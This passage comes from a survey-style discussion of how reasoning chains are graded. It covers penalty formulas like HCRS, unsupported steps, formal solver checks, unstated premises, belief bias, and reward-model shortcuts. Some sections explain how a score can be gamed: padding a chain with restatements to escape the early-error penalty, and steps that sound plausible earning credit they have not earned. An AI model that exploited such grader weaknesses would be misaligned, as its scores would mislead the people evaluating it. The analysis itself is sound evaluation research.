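The validity score did help Xia and colleagues estimate what share of the right answers from maths models of the time had at least one invalid step. The estimated share fell as models became more accurate, then levelled off at around 20%. WizardMath 7B V1.1 solved 31.0% of MATH problems and an older 70B version solved 18.7%, but their estimated shares were almost the same, at 16.7% and 16.5%. Human checks of two other models gave 29.2% and 28.3%, close to ReasonEval's 29.8% and 31.3%. But those checks had helped to set the threshold for an invalid step, so they don't confirm the estimates independently.

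### Taking off marks for early errors

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, keep the mean as a starting point and then subtract penalties. Their benchmark, ReasoningMath-Plus, has 150 problems that mostly test whether a model can combine several constraints. Each comes with a skeleton, a short list of claims that a correct solution needs. Gemini 3 Pro compares a candidate's steps with the skeleton and marks each one 1 or 0. The Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score (HCRS) combines these marks:

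HCRS = 10 × (steps passed ÷ N) − length penalty − early-error penalty

N is the number of steps in the chain, and the lowest possible score is 0. For a reference length of L steps, the length penalty is:

4 × r × eʳ, where r = |N − L| ÷ L

Chains shorter than the reference lose one and a half times as much, but the penalty never exceeds 3 points. If the first error is at step t, the other penalty is:

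5 × (1 − H(t − 1) ÷ H_max) for t up to 25, and 0 after that

H is the cumulative hazard, the running total of the hazard at each step. The hazard at a step is the proportion of chains with no earlier errors that go wrong there. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues estimated H from chains by 14 models, in which first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. The deduction is the full 5 points for an error in the first step and smaller for later errors.

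Suppose the reference for the Pump 7 problem has four steps, the judge passes everything except S3, and H has reached a tenth of its maximum by step 2. The starting score is 7.5, with no length penalty and an early-error penalty of 4.5, so the final score is 3.0. That seems more sensible than 7.5 for a chain whose conclusion depends on an invented fact.

But a candidate can avoid the early-error penalty by adding enough filler. A six-step chain already loses the full 3 points for length against a four-step reference, so further steps add no length penalty. If the candidate added 23 restatements before S3, S3 would become step 26 and escape the early-error penalty entirely. The chain would score 9.6 − 3, or 6.6, while a completely valid chain of the same length would score 7.0. This assumes that the judge passes the restatements; the filler wouldn't work if the judge failed them for being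 unnecessary. Even so, a missing link is just as serious at step 26 as at step 3. The formula bases its deductions on where errors usually occur, which doesn't determine how much it should deduct for them.

#### What the penalties changed

The best HCRS was 4.89 out of 10, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the penalties typically took off about 3 points. A combined score, weighted 70% on HCRS and 30% on the final answer, averaged 4.36 and reached 5.14 at best. The best score for answers alone was 5.8. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues conclude that answer grading can overestimate how well models reason. They may be right, but the size of the gap depends partly on how many points they chose to deduct for length and early errors.

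They also describe 66 of the 996 solutions with right answers as "lucky guesses" because their HCRS was 3 or lower. A single failed step can produce such a score. A ten-step chain that fails only at step 1 starts with 9 points and loses 5 for the early error and perhaps 3 for the chain's length, which leaves 1. Some of the 66 may well have been lucky guesses, but a low score alone doesn't show that they were.

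The case against plain averaging is somewhat stronger. The team also trained a process reward model and averaged its step scores. The lowest-ranked model then scored about 23% below the top one (6.58 against 8.50), compared with about 52% below under HCRS. They attribute the narrower range to averaging, which gives credit for valid steps in flawed chains. However, HCRS also used a different judge, which could see the skeleton.

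A fairer test applied the same penalties to the reward model's own verdicts. The model's average correlation with human marks rose from 0.604 to 0.633, and the correlation for Gemini judging without the skeleton rose from 0.637 to 0.642. Even these small gains probably arose in part because the penalties brought the automatic scores closer to the human annotators' marking scheme, which already took off up to a point for redundancy and up to another for an early first error.

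## What counts as an unsupported step

A step is unsupported if its claim does not follow from the given facts and the sound steps before it, whether or not the claim is true. If "follows" means logical entailment, the earlier steps make no difference, because the facts already entail those steps and anything that follows from them. The earlier steps do matter under textual entailment, because the facts may entail one step, and that step may entail the next, without the facts alone entailing the second step.

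People confuse this fault with at least five other things. The table gives a Pump 7 example of each, with cited premises in brackets. One example brings back the seventh fact (P7), that every pump with a new valve has a pressure gauge.

| Confused with | Example | Follows from its cited premises? | Follows from all the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "Pump 7 was inspected in March" (P1, P3), when the inspectors had in fact missed it | Yes | Yes |
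| Contradicted | "Pump 7 does not have a new valve" (P3) | No | No, they rule it out |
| True but not derivable here | "Pump 7 has a pressure gauge" (S2), when it really does have one | No | No |
| Derivable, but with the wrong premises cited | The same step, with P7 added to the problem | No | Yes |
| Irrelevant | "At least one pump passed the April test" (P5) | Yes | Yes |

Only the second and third examples are unsupported.

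In the first example, the mistake is in P1, which the problem supplied, so the candidate reasoned correctly from bad information. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) apply the same rule in REVEAL, their benchmark from *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. One of their chains gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but they count the conclusion as logically correct. They also examined 40 claims for which they had found no support in the Wikipedia passages they retrieved, and 21 were true.

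A contradicted step is always unsupported if the facts are consistent, but an unsupported step often contradicts nothing. Even specialists can confuse the two. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that classifies each step as entailed, contradicted, or consistent but not entailed. In its example, Charlie was born in 2005 and a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, so Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. According to the paper, the checker would find a contradiction if the step were "at most 15" instead. But someone who is at most 18 could be 10, so the altered step is consistent with the premises and merely unsupported.

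The fourth example is a citation error. S2 contains no information about gauges, so S3 does not follow from its cited premises, even with P7 added to the problem. S3 does follow from the full set of facts, because P1 to P3 establish the new valve and P7 supplies the gauge. A grader that checks only the cited premises would treat this step like an invention, while one that checks only the full set of facts would miss the bad citation.

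S4 in the original chain passes both tests but still relies on S3. Ansari and Liza therefore do not count a step as established if it cites an earlier step that failed.

A step can be supported but irrelevant. The claim that at least one pump passed the April test is sound, but the candidate's argument about valves does not need it. For Jacovi and colleagues, an irrelevant step does not invalidate a chain. A step can also be both irrelevant and unsupported, like "Pump 7 is painted green".

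### The formal check

A program can run both tests by translating the text into first-order logic, a notation for stating which things have which properties and what holds for all of them. It then passes the formulas to a solver, which looks for a possible case that makes them all true or proves that there is none. The procedure is:

1. Translate the cited premises and the step's claim.
2. Ask the solver whether the premises can all be true together. If they can't, stop.
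3. Add the negation of the claim to the premises and ask again. If there is now no possible case, the claim follows.
4. If the claim fails, repeat the test with all the given facts as premises.

For S3, the solver receives two formulas, where ¬ means "not":

NewValve(pump7)

¬Gauge(pump7)

Both can be true, since a pump can have a new valve and no gauge, so S3 fails. P7 would add a third formula:

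∀x (NewValve(x) → Gauge(x))

This means that anything with a new valve has a gauge. The three formulas cannot all be true at once, so the claim follows once P7 is available.

The check on the premises has to come first because contradictory premises entail everything. If the problem also included the premise that Pump 7 does not have a new valve, no case would satisfy all the premises, even before anyone negated a claim. The solver would then report that any claim follows, including both that the pump is certified and that it is not.

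A solver also checks only the formulas it receives. If the translating model corrects a faulty step, the check will pass something the candidate never wrote. Ansari and Liza therefore instructed their model to translate a wrong step into the formula for the same wrong statement, and to leave a blank if the problem's vocabulary couldn't express it.

### Human-written proofs under the formal check

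Six annotators with a background in formal logic wrote the proofs in *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024). They cited one or two premises for each step and worked in pairs to check each other's proofs. Proofs of six or more steps took about an hour each. Despite this care, the example proof in the paper cites a step, D10, that is missing from the proof.

In October 2026, Ansari and Liza reported a formal check of these proofs, using OpenAI's o3-mini as translator and Z3 as solver. They began with 871 problems that had a written proof and kept 386 whose answer was definitely true or false and was supported by the dataset's own formulas without repair. The 386 proofs contained 1,514 steps. o3-mini could not produce a usable translation for 143, and another 66 had structural faults, usually a citation of a missing step. Z3 tested the remaining 1,305.

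| Result | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from its cited premises | 1,075 |
| Fails, but follows from all the given facts | 191 |
| Fails both tests because of a human reasoning error | 21 |
| Fails both because of a translation error | 11 |
| Fails both because of an error in the dataset's formulas | 7 |

Of the 386 proofs, 202 (52.3%) passed fully, which means that every translated step followed from its cited premises and the proof reached the required answer. One incomplete citation is enough to fail a proof, so the pass rate doesn't measure how well people reason. Of the 230 steps that failed the first test, 191 followed once Z3 could use all the facts. Confirmed human reasoning errors account for 1.6% of the tested steps, but Ansari and Liza looked for them by hand only among the 39 steps that failed both tests.

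A typical citation error comes from a problem about Heinrich Schmidt. The first premise is that he was a German politician, and the second is that he sat in the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer concluded that some German politician had belonged to both bodies, but cited only the second premise.

In one of the 21 human errors, a premise denies that Harry Styles's "As It Was" is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it is neither, but the premise allows one of the two to be true, and nothing else in the problem gives the song's date. The song came out in 2022, so the claim that it isn't from the 12th century is true, but the problem does not support it.

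The other failures came from mismatched formulas and were not the writers' fault. One writer read "Wildfeed exists as an unannounced program" and correctly concluded that Wildfeed is a program. In the dataset's formula, "Wildfeed" is a kind of thing, but o3-mini translated it as the name of one thing, so the formulas did not match. In another problem, Bob is a businessman in the text but only a business person in the dataset's formula, so the solver rejected a step that just repeated the text.

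Translation errors can also affect steps that pass. Ansari and Liza compared 50 randomly chosen passing steps with their formulas and judged 46 translations faithful. Three of the other four were stronger than the original sentence. This is mostly harmless, because if the stronger claim follows, so does the weaker one, but it can be a problem when a later step relies on the stronger claim. They did not check the translations of the 191 steps that passed only the second test, so some of those may have poor translations rather than poor citations.

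#### What this means for gold chains

Researchers often treat a human-written reference as a gold chain that a candidate's work should match. How much the errors in P-FOLIO matter depends on how a grader uses the reference. If the grader only looks for the reference's claims in the candidate's work, most of the 191 miscited steps do no harm, because their claims follow from the problem.

Steps with too little support matter if the grader uses the links between steps. Yu and colleagues propose a test in which a model is given a step's premises and decides whether the step's claim is true. The expected answer is always "true", so a model that rightly objected to the Schmidt step would be marked wrong. By Ansari and Liza's count, up to 17.6% of the tested steps could cause this problem. Training an entailment model on such steps would also teach it to accept claims with too little support.

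Some formulas in FOLIO, the dataset that supplied P-FOLIO's problems, are wrong. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked 275 entries by hand and found that 42.5% contained an incorrect formula. In 17.8%, a sentence had more than one defensible translation, though the dataset accepted only one. They then asked models to translate the sentences. Google's Gemma 4 31B was 50.9% accurate when graded against the original formulas and 74.2% accurate against the corrected ones. The model also received a corrected vocabulary, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, a large share of its apparent mistakes came from errors in the reference formulas.

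A mismatch between a candidate chain and the gold chain is a reason to check both. Even a flawless gold chain is only one possible proof. In a pilot for P-FOLIO, different annotators sometimes proved the same conclusion in different ways, but the final dataset has one proof per problem, written by one person.

### Explanations with missing premises

Explanations written to help a reader understand an answer are much less complete than those in P-FOLIO, whose writers were trying to write complete proofs. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) sampled 100 human explanations from each of three datasets. WorldTree and QASC explain answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, and e-SNLI explains labels from the Stanford entailment corpus. Researchers translated each explanation into logic and put it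 in one of five classes.

| Class | Average share |
|---|---|
| Valid, with every premise needed | 20.42% |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 21.91% |
| Invalid, but one plausible premise would fix it | 26.00% |
| Invalid because of a logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all" | 11.19% |
| Invalid, with no discernible argument | 20.47% |

On average, nearly 58% of the explanations were invalid. The share was 37.25% in e-SNLI, 61.23% in WorldTree and 74.51% in QASC, where the format limits an explanation to two facts. When two annotators labelled the same explanation, they chose the same class only 72% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

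The largest class of invalid explanations needs only a reasonable extra premise to become valid, so these figures are less bad than they sound. Still, nearly a third of all the explanations, which came from standard research datasets, had a logical error or no recognisable argument. For example, the official answer to a QASC question about what plants require for reproduction is "animals". The explanation is that plants need seed dispersal and animals "probably" disperse seeds. Wind could also disperse them, so the explanation does not show that plants need animals.

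### Unstated premises

Deciding whether a step is unsupported is hardest when a premise is missing. For example, Charlie's birth in 2005 does not logically entail that he is at most 18 in 2023. The conclusion also needs the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, which most people would not write down. The step is supported only if that rule counts as given.

One view is that a grader should fill in any missing premise that a competent reader would. Textual entailment has allowed this from the start. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), one pair in the second PASCAL contest depends on knowing that a country's president is also a citizen of that country. The opposing view is that a grader should credit only what the candidate wrote, because the grader can't know whether the candidate had the missing premise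 in mind.

#### A routine omission

Suppose P3 were "Pump 7 is in the boiler room, and the boiler room is in the east wing," and a candidate concluded that Pump 7 is in the east wing. A solver would reject this step because no formula encodes the rule that anything in a room is also in the wing containing that room.

Taking off a mark here would be unreasonable, because nobody doubts the missing premise and the grader learns nothing about the candidate's reasoning from its omission. The strict view would also reward candidates for padding their work with obvious statements.

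Some evidence suggests that strict checking rejects most ordinary reasoning. VeriCoT writes out the premises a step needs, then uses them to test the step. On a set of tax-law questions, 15.2% of reasoning chains passed when it supplied these premises and 0.6% when it didn't. On biomedical questions, the figures were 25.3% and 2.9%. But the two versions of VeriCoT also used different rules for checking steps, and its premises include facts taken from the problem as well as common knowledge, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of supplying what the candidate left unsaid.

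A skipped step is easier to deal with than a missing premise. If a candidate goes straight from P1, P2 and P3 to the new valve without mentioning the March inspection, the facts still entail the claim, so the grader doesn't need to add a premise. Lee and Hockenmaier treat such gaps as a problem of coherence, or whether a reader can follow the chain, which they regard as more subjective than validity. For example, one dataset marks the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary part of an explanation, and another marks it as unnecessary.

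#### An omission that carries the argument

Now suppose the candidate leaves out S3 and goes straight from S2 and P4 to the conclusion that Pump 7 is certified. P4 requires a new valve and a gauge, but the candidate has established only that the pump has a new valve. A charitable grader who believes that new valves usually come with gauges might supply the missing premise and give full marks. The candidate would then score higher by omitting the doubtful claim than by stating it, because a grader can question a stated claim.

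The strict view gives the right result here and would also have caught the error about "As It Was". Any grader who knows the song could supply its date and accept the step without noticing that the writer had misunderstood what it means to deny that two things are both true.

Charity also needs a limit, because a grader can make any step valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". Few people would supply that premise, but "what any competent reader would supply" is still an imprecise standard. In REVEAL, five annotators judged each step, and Jacovi and colleagues studied 199 factual claims from chains on which agreement was poor. In about a quarter of these, part of the difficulty was that some annotators used general knowledge that others did not. Some would not assume that a civil war takes place within one country, or that an animal with prey is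 a predator.

Brunello and colleagues found the same difficulty in FOLIO. In about 2% of cases, the official answer followed only if the solver assumed background knowledge that the problem did not state, and the researchers could not tell whether this was allowed.

#### Where to draw the line

Even experts can be charitable about the wrong gap. Valentino and colleagues discuss a question about which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type. The explanation says that seed type is inherited, that inherited traits are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired traits. There are two gaps:

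- The explanation never says that the environment affects only acquired traits.
- It also never says that a trait affected by a change in the environment is affected by the environment.

Valentino and colleagues charitably read "only" into the explanation, then classed it as invalid because of the second gap. But the second gap is trivial, while the missing "only" matters because that word rules out seed type. A grader who wanted to know whether a student understood the question would do better to forgive the second gap and ask about the missing "only".

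*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle position. It rates arguments from 1 to 5 for sufficiency, meaning whether the premises give enough reason to believe the conclusion. An argument that omits something too minor to affect an ordinary reader's reasoning can still get 4 and pass. One with a substantial gap gets 3 or less and fails.

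In one of their examples, the question is which acclaimed director made the mob films that the actor Frank Vincent appeared in. The argument for Ralph De Vito is that Vincent appeared in several mob films and that De Vito directed several. It scores 3 because nothing connects Vincent to De Vito's films. Martin Scorsese, another of the possible answers, also directed several mob films, so the same argument would support him equally well. A gap is not routine if a grader could fill it just as easily in favour of a rival answer.

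Weir and colleagues' annotators gave matching labels 79% of the time, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets with much vaguer instructions. This suggests graders can learn to treat gaps more consistently, although the annotators were four of the researchers and had a list of more than 30 conditions to help them.

Neither view handles both Pump 7 omissions well, but a grader can get both right by writing down the missing premise and judging it separately. The premise passes if a competent reader would accept it without knowing which answer it helps. Such a reader would easily accept "Whatever is in a room is in the wing that contains the room", but not "Pump 7 has a pressure gauge", because the six facts don't show whether it has one.

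VeriCoT comes close to this by having a language model judge the premises it has written. The judge rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, and 77% to 81% of them necessary. But its input included the step each premise was meant to support, which could make a convenient premise look more reasonable than it is.

Whether a step needs support also depends on what the problem is about. A grader marking a history essay can assume that a civil war takes place within one country, unless the question asks what makes a war a civil war.

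## Why graders credit plausible steps that do not follow

Random mistakes about unsupported steps tend to even out when a grader marks many chains. Mistakes that favour steps which sound right are worse, because candidates can learn to write such steps. The worry rests on three premises:

1. Graders respond partly to how plausible a step sounds.
2. Plausibility and support come apart.
3. When people select chains or train models with a grader's scores, the chains drift towards steps that are plausible but unsupported.

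If all three premises are true, scores become less reliable the more people use them to pick or train models. The first premise can be true even if graders respond mainly to support. As long as plausibility has some effect on the score, a candidate who can't support S3, the claim that Pump 7 has a gauge, can still score higher by making it sound more plausible. Selection and training make models drift towards plausible but unsupported steps only if the other two premises are also true.

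### A missing rule in LogicGraph

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 900 logic problems for *LogicGraph*. A program started from a conclusion, picked a basic form of argument such as "if A then B, and A, so B", and created the premises that argument needed. It then treated some of those premises as conclusions and repeated the process, branching so that each problem had 2 to 19 different proofs. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, turned the symbols into a story, such as one about a team studying drought-resistant wheat. Finally, the solver Prover9 confirmed that every step followed, that the facts supported the conclusion and that the facts didn't contradict each other.

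The researchers asked models to find as many proofs as they could and to cite the support for each step. In one problem, Rule 5 has this form:

Operational and Dispensers → Controlled

The model QwQ-32B had established "Operational" in an earlier step and took "Dispensers" from the given facts. It concluded "Controlled" from these two without citing Rule 5. The equivalent in the Pump 7 chain would be citing the valve and the gauge for S4 but omitting P4, the rule that makes them sufficient. Prover9 rejected the step, but the model judges passed it. Wu and colleagues call this gap-filling, since the judges seem to have supplied the missing rule themselves.

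They also compared judges with human experts, who appear to have been four graduate students among the paper's co-authors.

| Grader | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.25% | 71.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, thinking version | 87.19% | 83.59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.11% | 83.91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash translates, Prover9 checks | 97.57% | 94.85% |
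| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translates, Prover9 checks | 98.80% | 95.22% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the experts on 77% of steps when it judged them itself. Agreement rose to 99% when it only translated the steps for Prover9 to check, even though it no longer had the reference proofs it was given as a judge. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the formal check.

These problems suit a formal check unusually well because their sentences were derived from formulas, and the translating model was given examples that paired sentences with formulas. By contrast, o3-mini failed to translate about 9% of the steps in the human-written proofs in P-FOLIO. The 98.80% figure is therefore probably close to the best result we can expect.

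The agreement rates don't show whether the judges were too generous or too harsh. Wu and colleagues describe one error of each kind. In the overly harsh judgment, the premises were "A or B", "if A, then not C" and "if B, then not C". The step was "not C", which follows from them, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected it when acting as judge.

The QwQ-32B case is also a mild example of gap-filling, because Rule 5 was in the problem. If the earlier step was sound, "Controlled" follows from the given facts, and the fault is a bad citation. A judge that saw the whole problem may have checked the step against all the given facts, while Prover9 used only the cited premises. A closer test of gap-filling would delete Rule 5 from the problem and see whether the judges still passed the step. Sadeddine and Suchanek ran this kind of test by deleting premises, and their small judge accepted about 24% of the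 invalid steps. There is no comparable figure for the newer judges in *LogicGraph*.

### Belief bias

To find out whether plausibility itself affects a grader, one has to vary it while keeping the logic fixed. Psychologists have done this for decades with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises link three categories. Consider this one:

- No dogs are cats.
- No canines are cats.
- So some dogs are canines.

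The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. Now consider another:

- All canines are cats.
- All canines are dogs.
- So some dogs are cats.

This conclusion is false, but it does follow if there are some canines. People tend to accept arguments like the first and reject arguments like the second, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments in which people tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions. This bias remained after controlling for some ways that people might misread the premises. Participants were also sensitive to logic, but belief influenced their judgments more when the arguments were invalid than when they were valid.

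Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe the two main explanations as selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity. Under selective scrutiny, people first consider whether they believe the conclusion, and check the logic only if they don't. A grader who did this and thought that new valves come with gauges would never check whether S3 follows. Under misinterpreted necessity, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily.

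Participants' comments as they worked give some support for selective scrutiny. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports that the 1983 study linked looking at the conclusion first to the influence of belief, and starting with the premises to better reasoning.

The evidence is mixed on whether clearer instructions help, as they should if people merely misunderstood the task. In the first experiment of *Debiasing by instruction*, belief bias persisted even though the instructions stressed logical necessity. This result conflicted with an earlier experiment by Newstead and colleagues. Telling a human grader to be strict may therefore not be enough.

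The bias includes both harshness towards unbelievable conclusions and generosity towards believable ones. *Necessity, possibility and belief* compared both kinds of conclusion with abstract or neutral ones. It found a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions, and significant evidence that people accepted believable ones more often. Only the generosity leads graders to credit unsupported steps, but the harshness also gives candidates a reason to prefer claims that sound right.

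#### The same test on language models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models to judge the validity of 1,280 syllogisms with either true or false conclusions. The models answered both directly and after writing out some reasoning. The table shows how often two of the models accepted each type of argument, next to the rates usually reported for the 1983 experiments. The human and model tests used different syllogisms, so the pattern within each column matters more than the differences between people and models.

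| Argument | People | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 89% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 56% | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 71% | 33% | 13% | 9% | 1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Neither model did this, but when Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it accepted a third of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and almost none of the other invalid arguments. Both groups covered the same logical forms, so this is good evidence that plausibility affects the verdict.

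Qwen3-14B's bias was mostly of a kind that would not lead a grader to credit unsupported steps. The model wrongly rejected 39% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but wrongly accepted only 9% of invalid arguments with believable ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues hide this difference when they average the effect on valid and invalid arguments into one number, the content effect. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a contest on judging syllogisms, uses a similar measure in its scoring. It divides a system's accuracy by a penalty that grows with the system's content effect (*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026).

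Written reasoning reduced the bias in both models, so a judge that reasons before it marks should be safer than one that returns a score immediately, as entailment models and many process reward models do. Even with written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B passed 13% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity when it judged arguments valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid, which gave a direction in the space of possible activity. They found a second direction, for true and false statements, the same way. In the layers where these directions could control the model's answers, their similarity was 0.48 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions computed for comparison, such as one for whether one category includes another,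 were much less similar to the validity direction.

Adding the truth direction could also flip a model's verdict on validity. This causal effect is stronger evidence than the similarity alone.

They then tried to correct the bias by adding the difference between a model's average activity in the two tasks. For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The correction seems to have spread the errors more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions without removing many of them. A grader corrected this way would favour plausible steps less but would still make about as many mistakes.

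### Shortcuts in entailment models

An entailment model can also go wrong by ignoring the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a basic text classifier on hypotheses alone. It labelled about 67% of pairs in the Stanford corpus correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. It could do this because the people who wrote the hypotheses used certain words more often with certain labels. Words like "outdoors" were more common in entailed hypotheses and words like "competition" in neutral ones. Both words appear in the examples about the horse and the broken-down aeroplane.

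A model that learned these clues could do well on the corpus without comparing the two texts. If it then graded a reasoning chain, its score for a step would depend on how the claim was worded rather than on whether it was supported.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found a different shortcut, word overlap. They wrote pairs in which the hypothesis used the premise's words but didn't follow from it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Models trained on a standard entailment dataset, including the then-new BERT, labelled most such pairs as entailed. Steps in a reasoning chain also share many words. S2 and S3 are both about something Pump 7 has, so word overlap would favour S3 even though a valve is not a gauge.

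These models are old, and large language models don't necessarily use the same shortcuts. But researchers still use specialised entailment models for logical work. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that starts with one and retrains it on syllogisms generated by fixed rules, so that it learns to separate validity from plausibility. The need for retraining suggests that ordinary entailment training doesn't teach the difference well.

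The shortcuts show that a model can score well on entailment benchmarks while giving too little weight to whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Neither shortcut is quite the same as responding to plausibility, though. "The doctor paid the actor," for example, is no more believable than its opposite.

### Reward models that hardly miss the question

A grader can't check whether a step follows from the given facts if it doesn't have them. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), Xu, Dong and colleagues tested whether reward models for mathematics depend on the question by comparing their scores for solutions with and without it. Removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing half the steps or leaving only the final answer.

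They also used reward models to select one solution from several. The table gives the average accuracy on four maths benchmarks for two of these tests, both of which used process reward models.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 67.4% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 67.2% | 31.1% |
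| Solution with a different question | 64.7% | 23.2% |

Selection with the question raised Llama's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, and selection without the question still raised it by 6.3 points. The Qwen result is less informative because selection raised Qwen's accuracy by only 3 points.

The bottom row shows that the reward models did use the question when given one. With the wrong question, using a reward model to select solutions gave no improvement for Llama and barely any for Qwen. Changing the numbers in the question also affected the scores, particularly on grade-school problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent with itself and with the question, without really working out whether it follows from the question.

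That may be too strong. A solution usually repeats much of the question, so removing the question doesn't remove all of its information. Someone who read only the lamp candidate's work could see that 300 ÷ 12 is not 24, but couldn't tell whether the warehouse had really received 14 crates. Reward models may therefore still be good at checking calculations. But the experiment shows that much of their performance doesn't require checking whether a solution's starting facts were given, which is the check S3 fails.

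### Edits that shouldn't change a score

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *EST-PRM*. They changed how a solution was written without changing its answer, then measured how its scores moved. Their 4,687 solutions came from 1,000 maths problems. They had planted an error in about half of the original set, while keeping the style the same, so that those solutions ended in wrong answers. They then made three kinds of edit:

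- Adding restatements, such as "To summarise the progress so far", followed by a paraphrase.
- Reordering steps that didn't depend on each other.
- Adding confident words, such as "clearly" or "by definition".

A good step scorer should score solutions with right answers higher than those with wrong answers, both before and after an edit. Shihab and colleagues measured this with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The last three columns show how much each edit lowered the correlation.

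| Model | Correlation before edits | Restatements | Reordering | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Llama-3-8B as a judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

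The judge in the bottom row is a general language model that marks the whole solution, included for comparison with the five step scorers.

Confident words made almost no difference, which counts against the simplest worry, that a candidate can gain marks just by sounding sure. Restatements and reordering mattered much more, and which was more harmful depended on the model. RLHFlow's scores changed little, but this isn't reassuring because they had little connection with correctness to begin with.

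The effect of restatements partly reflects averaging. All five step scorers used the mean step score. If a chain has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m restatements with an average of s, then:

change in mark = m ÷ (k + m) × (s − r)

Restatements therefore raise the mark only if they score above the chain's average. They often did with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, where 47.6% of solutions gained more than 10% of their original score. With Math-Shepherd, the average score fell slightly, but the scores became less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones.

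Some of the score changes after reordering may have been justified. Reviewers checked 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid. The researchers removed these, but similar faults probably remain among the unchecked solutions. The study shows that step scores depend on presentation, but because the researchers judged correctness by the final answer, it doesn't measure how graders score a solution with a right answer and an unsupported step.

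The correlations before any edits are more relevant to plausibility. None of the five step scorers had a correlation above 0.434 with the correctness of the answer. The planted errors were meant to be plausible, and reviewers found that 98% of a sample kept the original style. The low correlations fit the stronger claim that process reward models mainly detect fluency, although a model that was simply bad at the maths would produce similar numbers.

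#### A stable judge can still miss a change in meaning

A judge should respond to changes in substance as well as ignore changes in presentation, because a judge that passed everything would never change its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often a judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit and how often it changes its verdict after an edit that makes the original verdict wrong. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

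One test checked whether model judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, an edit might change "the method may improve performance in this basin" to "the method improves performance in all basins", or to "the method substantially and consistently improves performance". Across seven model judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

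The judges were about 12 percentage points less likely to notice when a claim was stated with more certainty, as when "may" was dropped, than when it was widened to cover more cases, as with "all basins". A reasoning chain can also overstate certainty, for example by turning "new valves usually come with gauges" into "Pump 7 has a gauge". But Chen and colleagues did not test reasoning chains, and judges might do better on a short proof whose premises are all listed.

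### How often plausibility and support come apart

Syllogisms show that a true conclusion may not follow from its premises, but researchers choose examples that show this. How often models draw such conclusions in their reasoning chains matters more.

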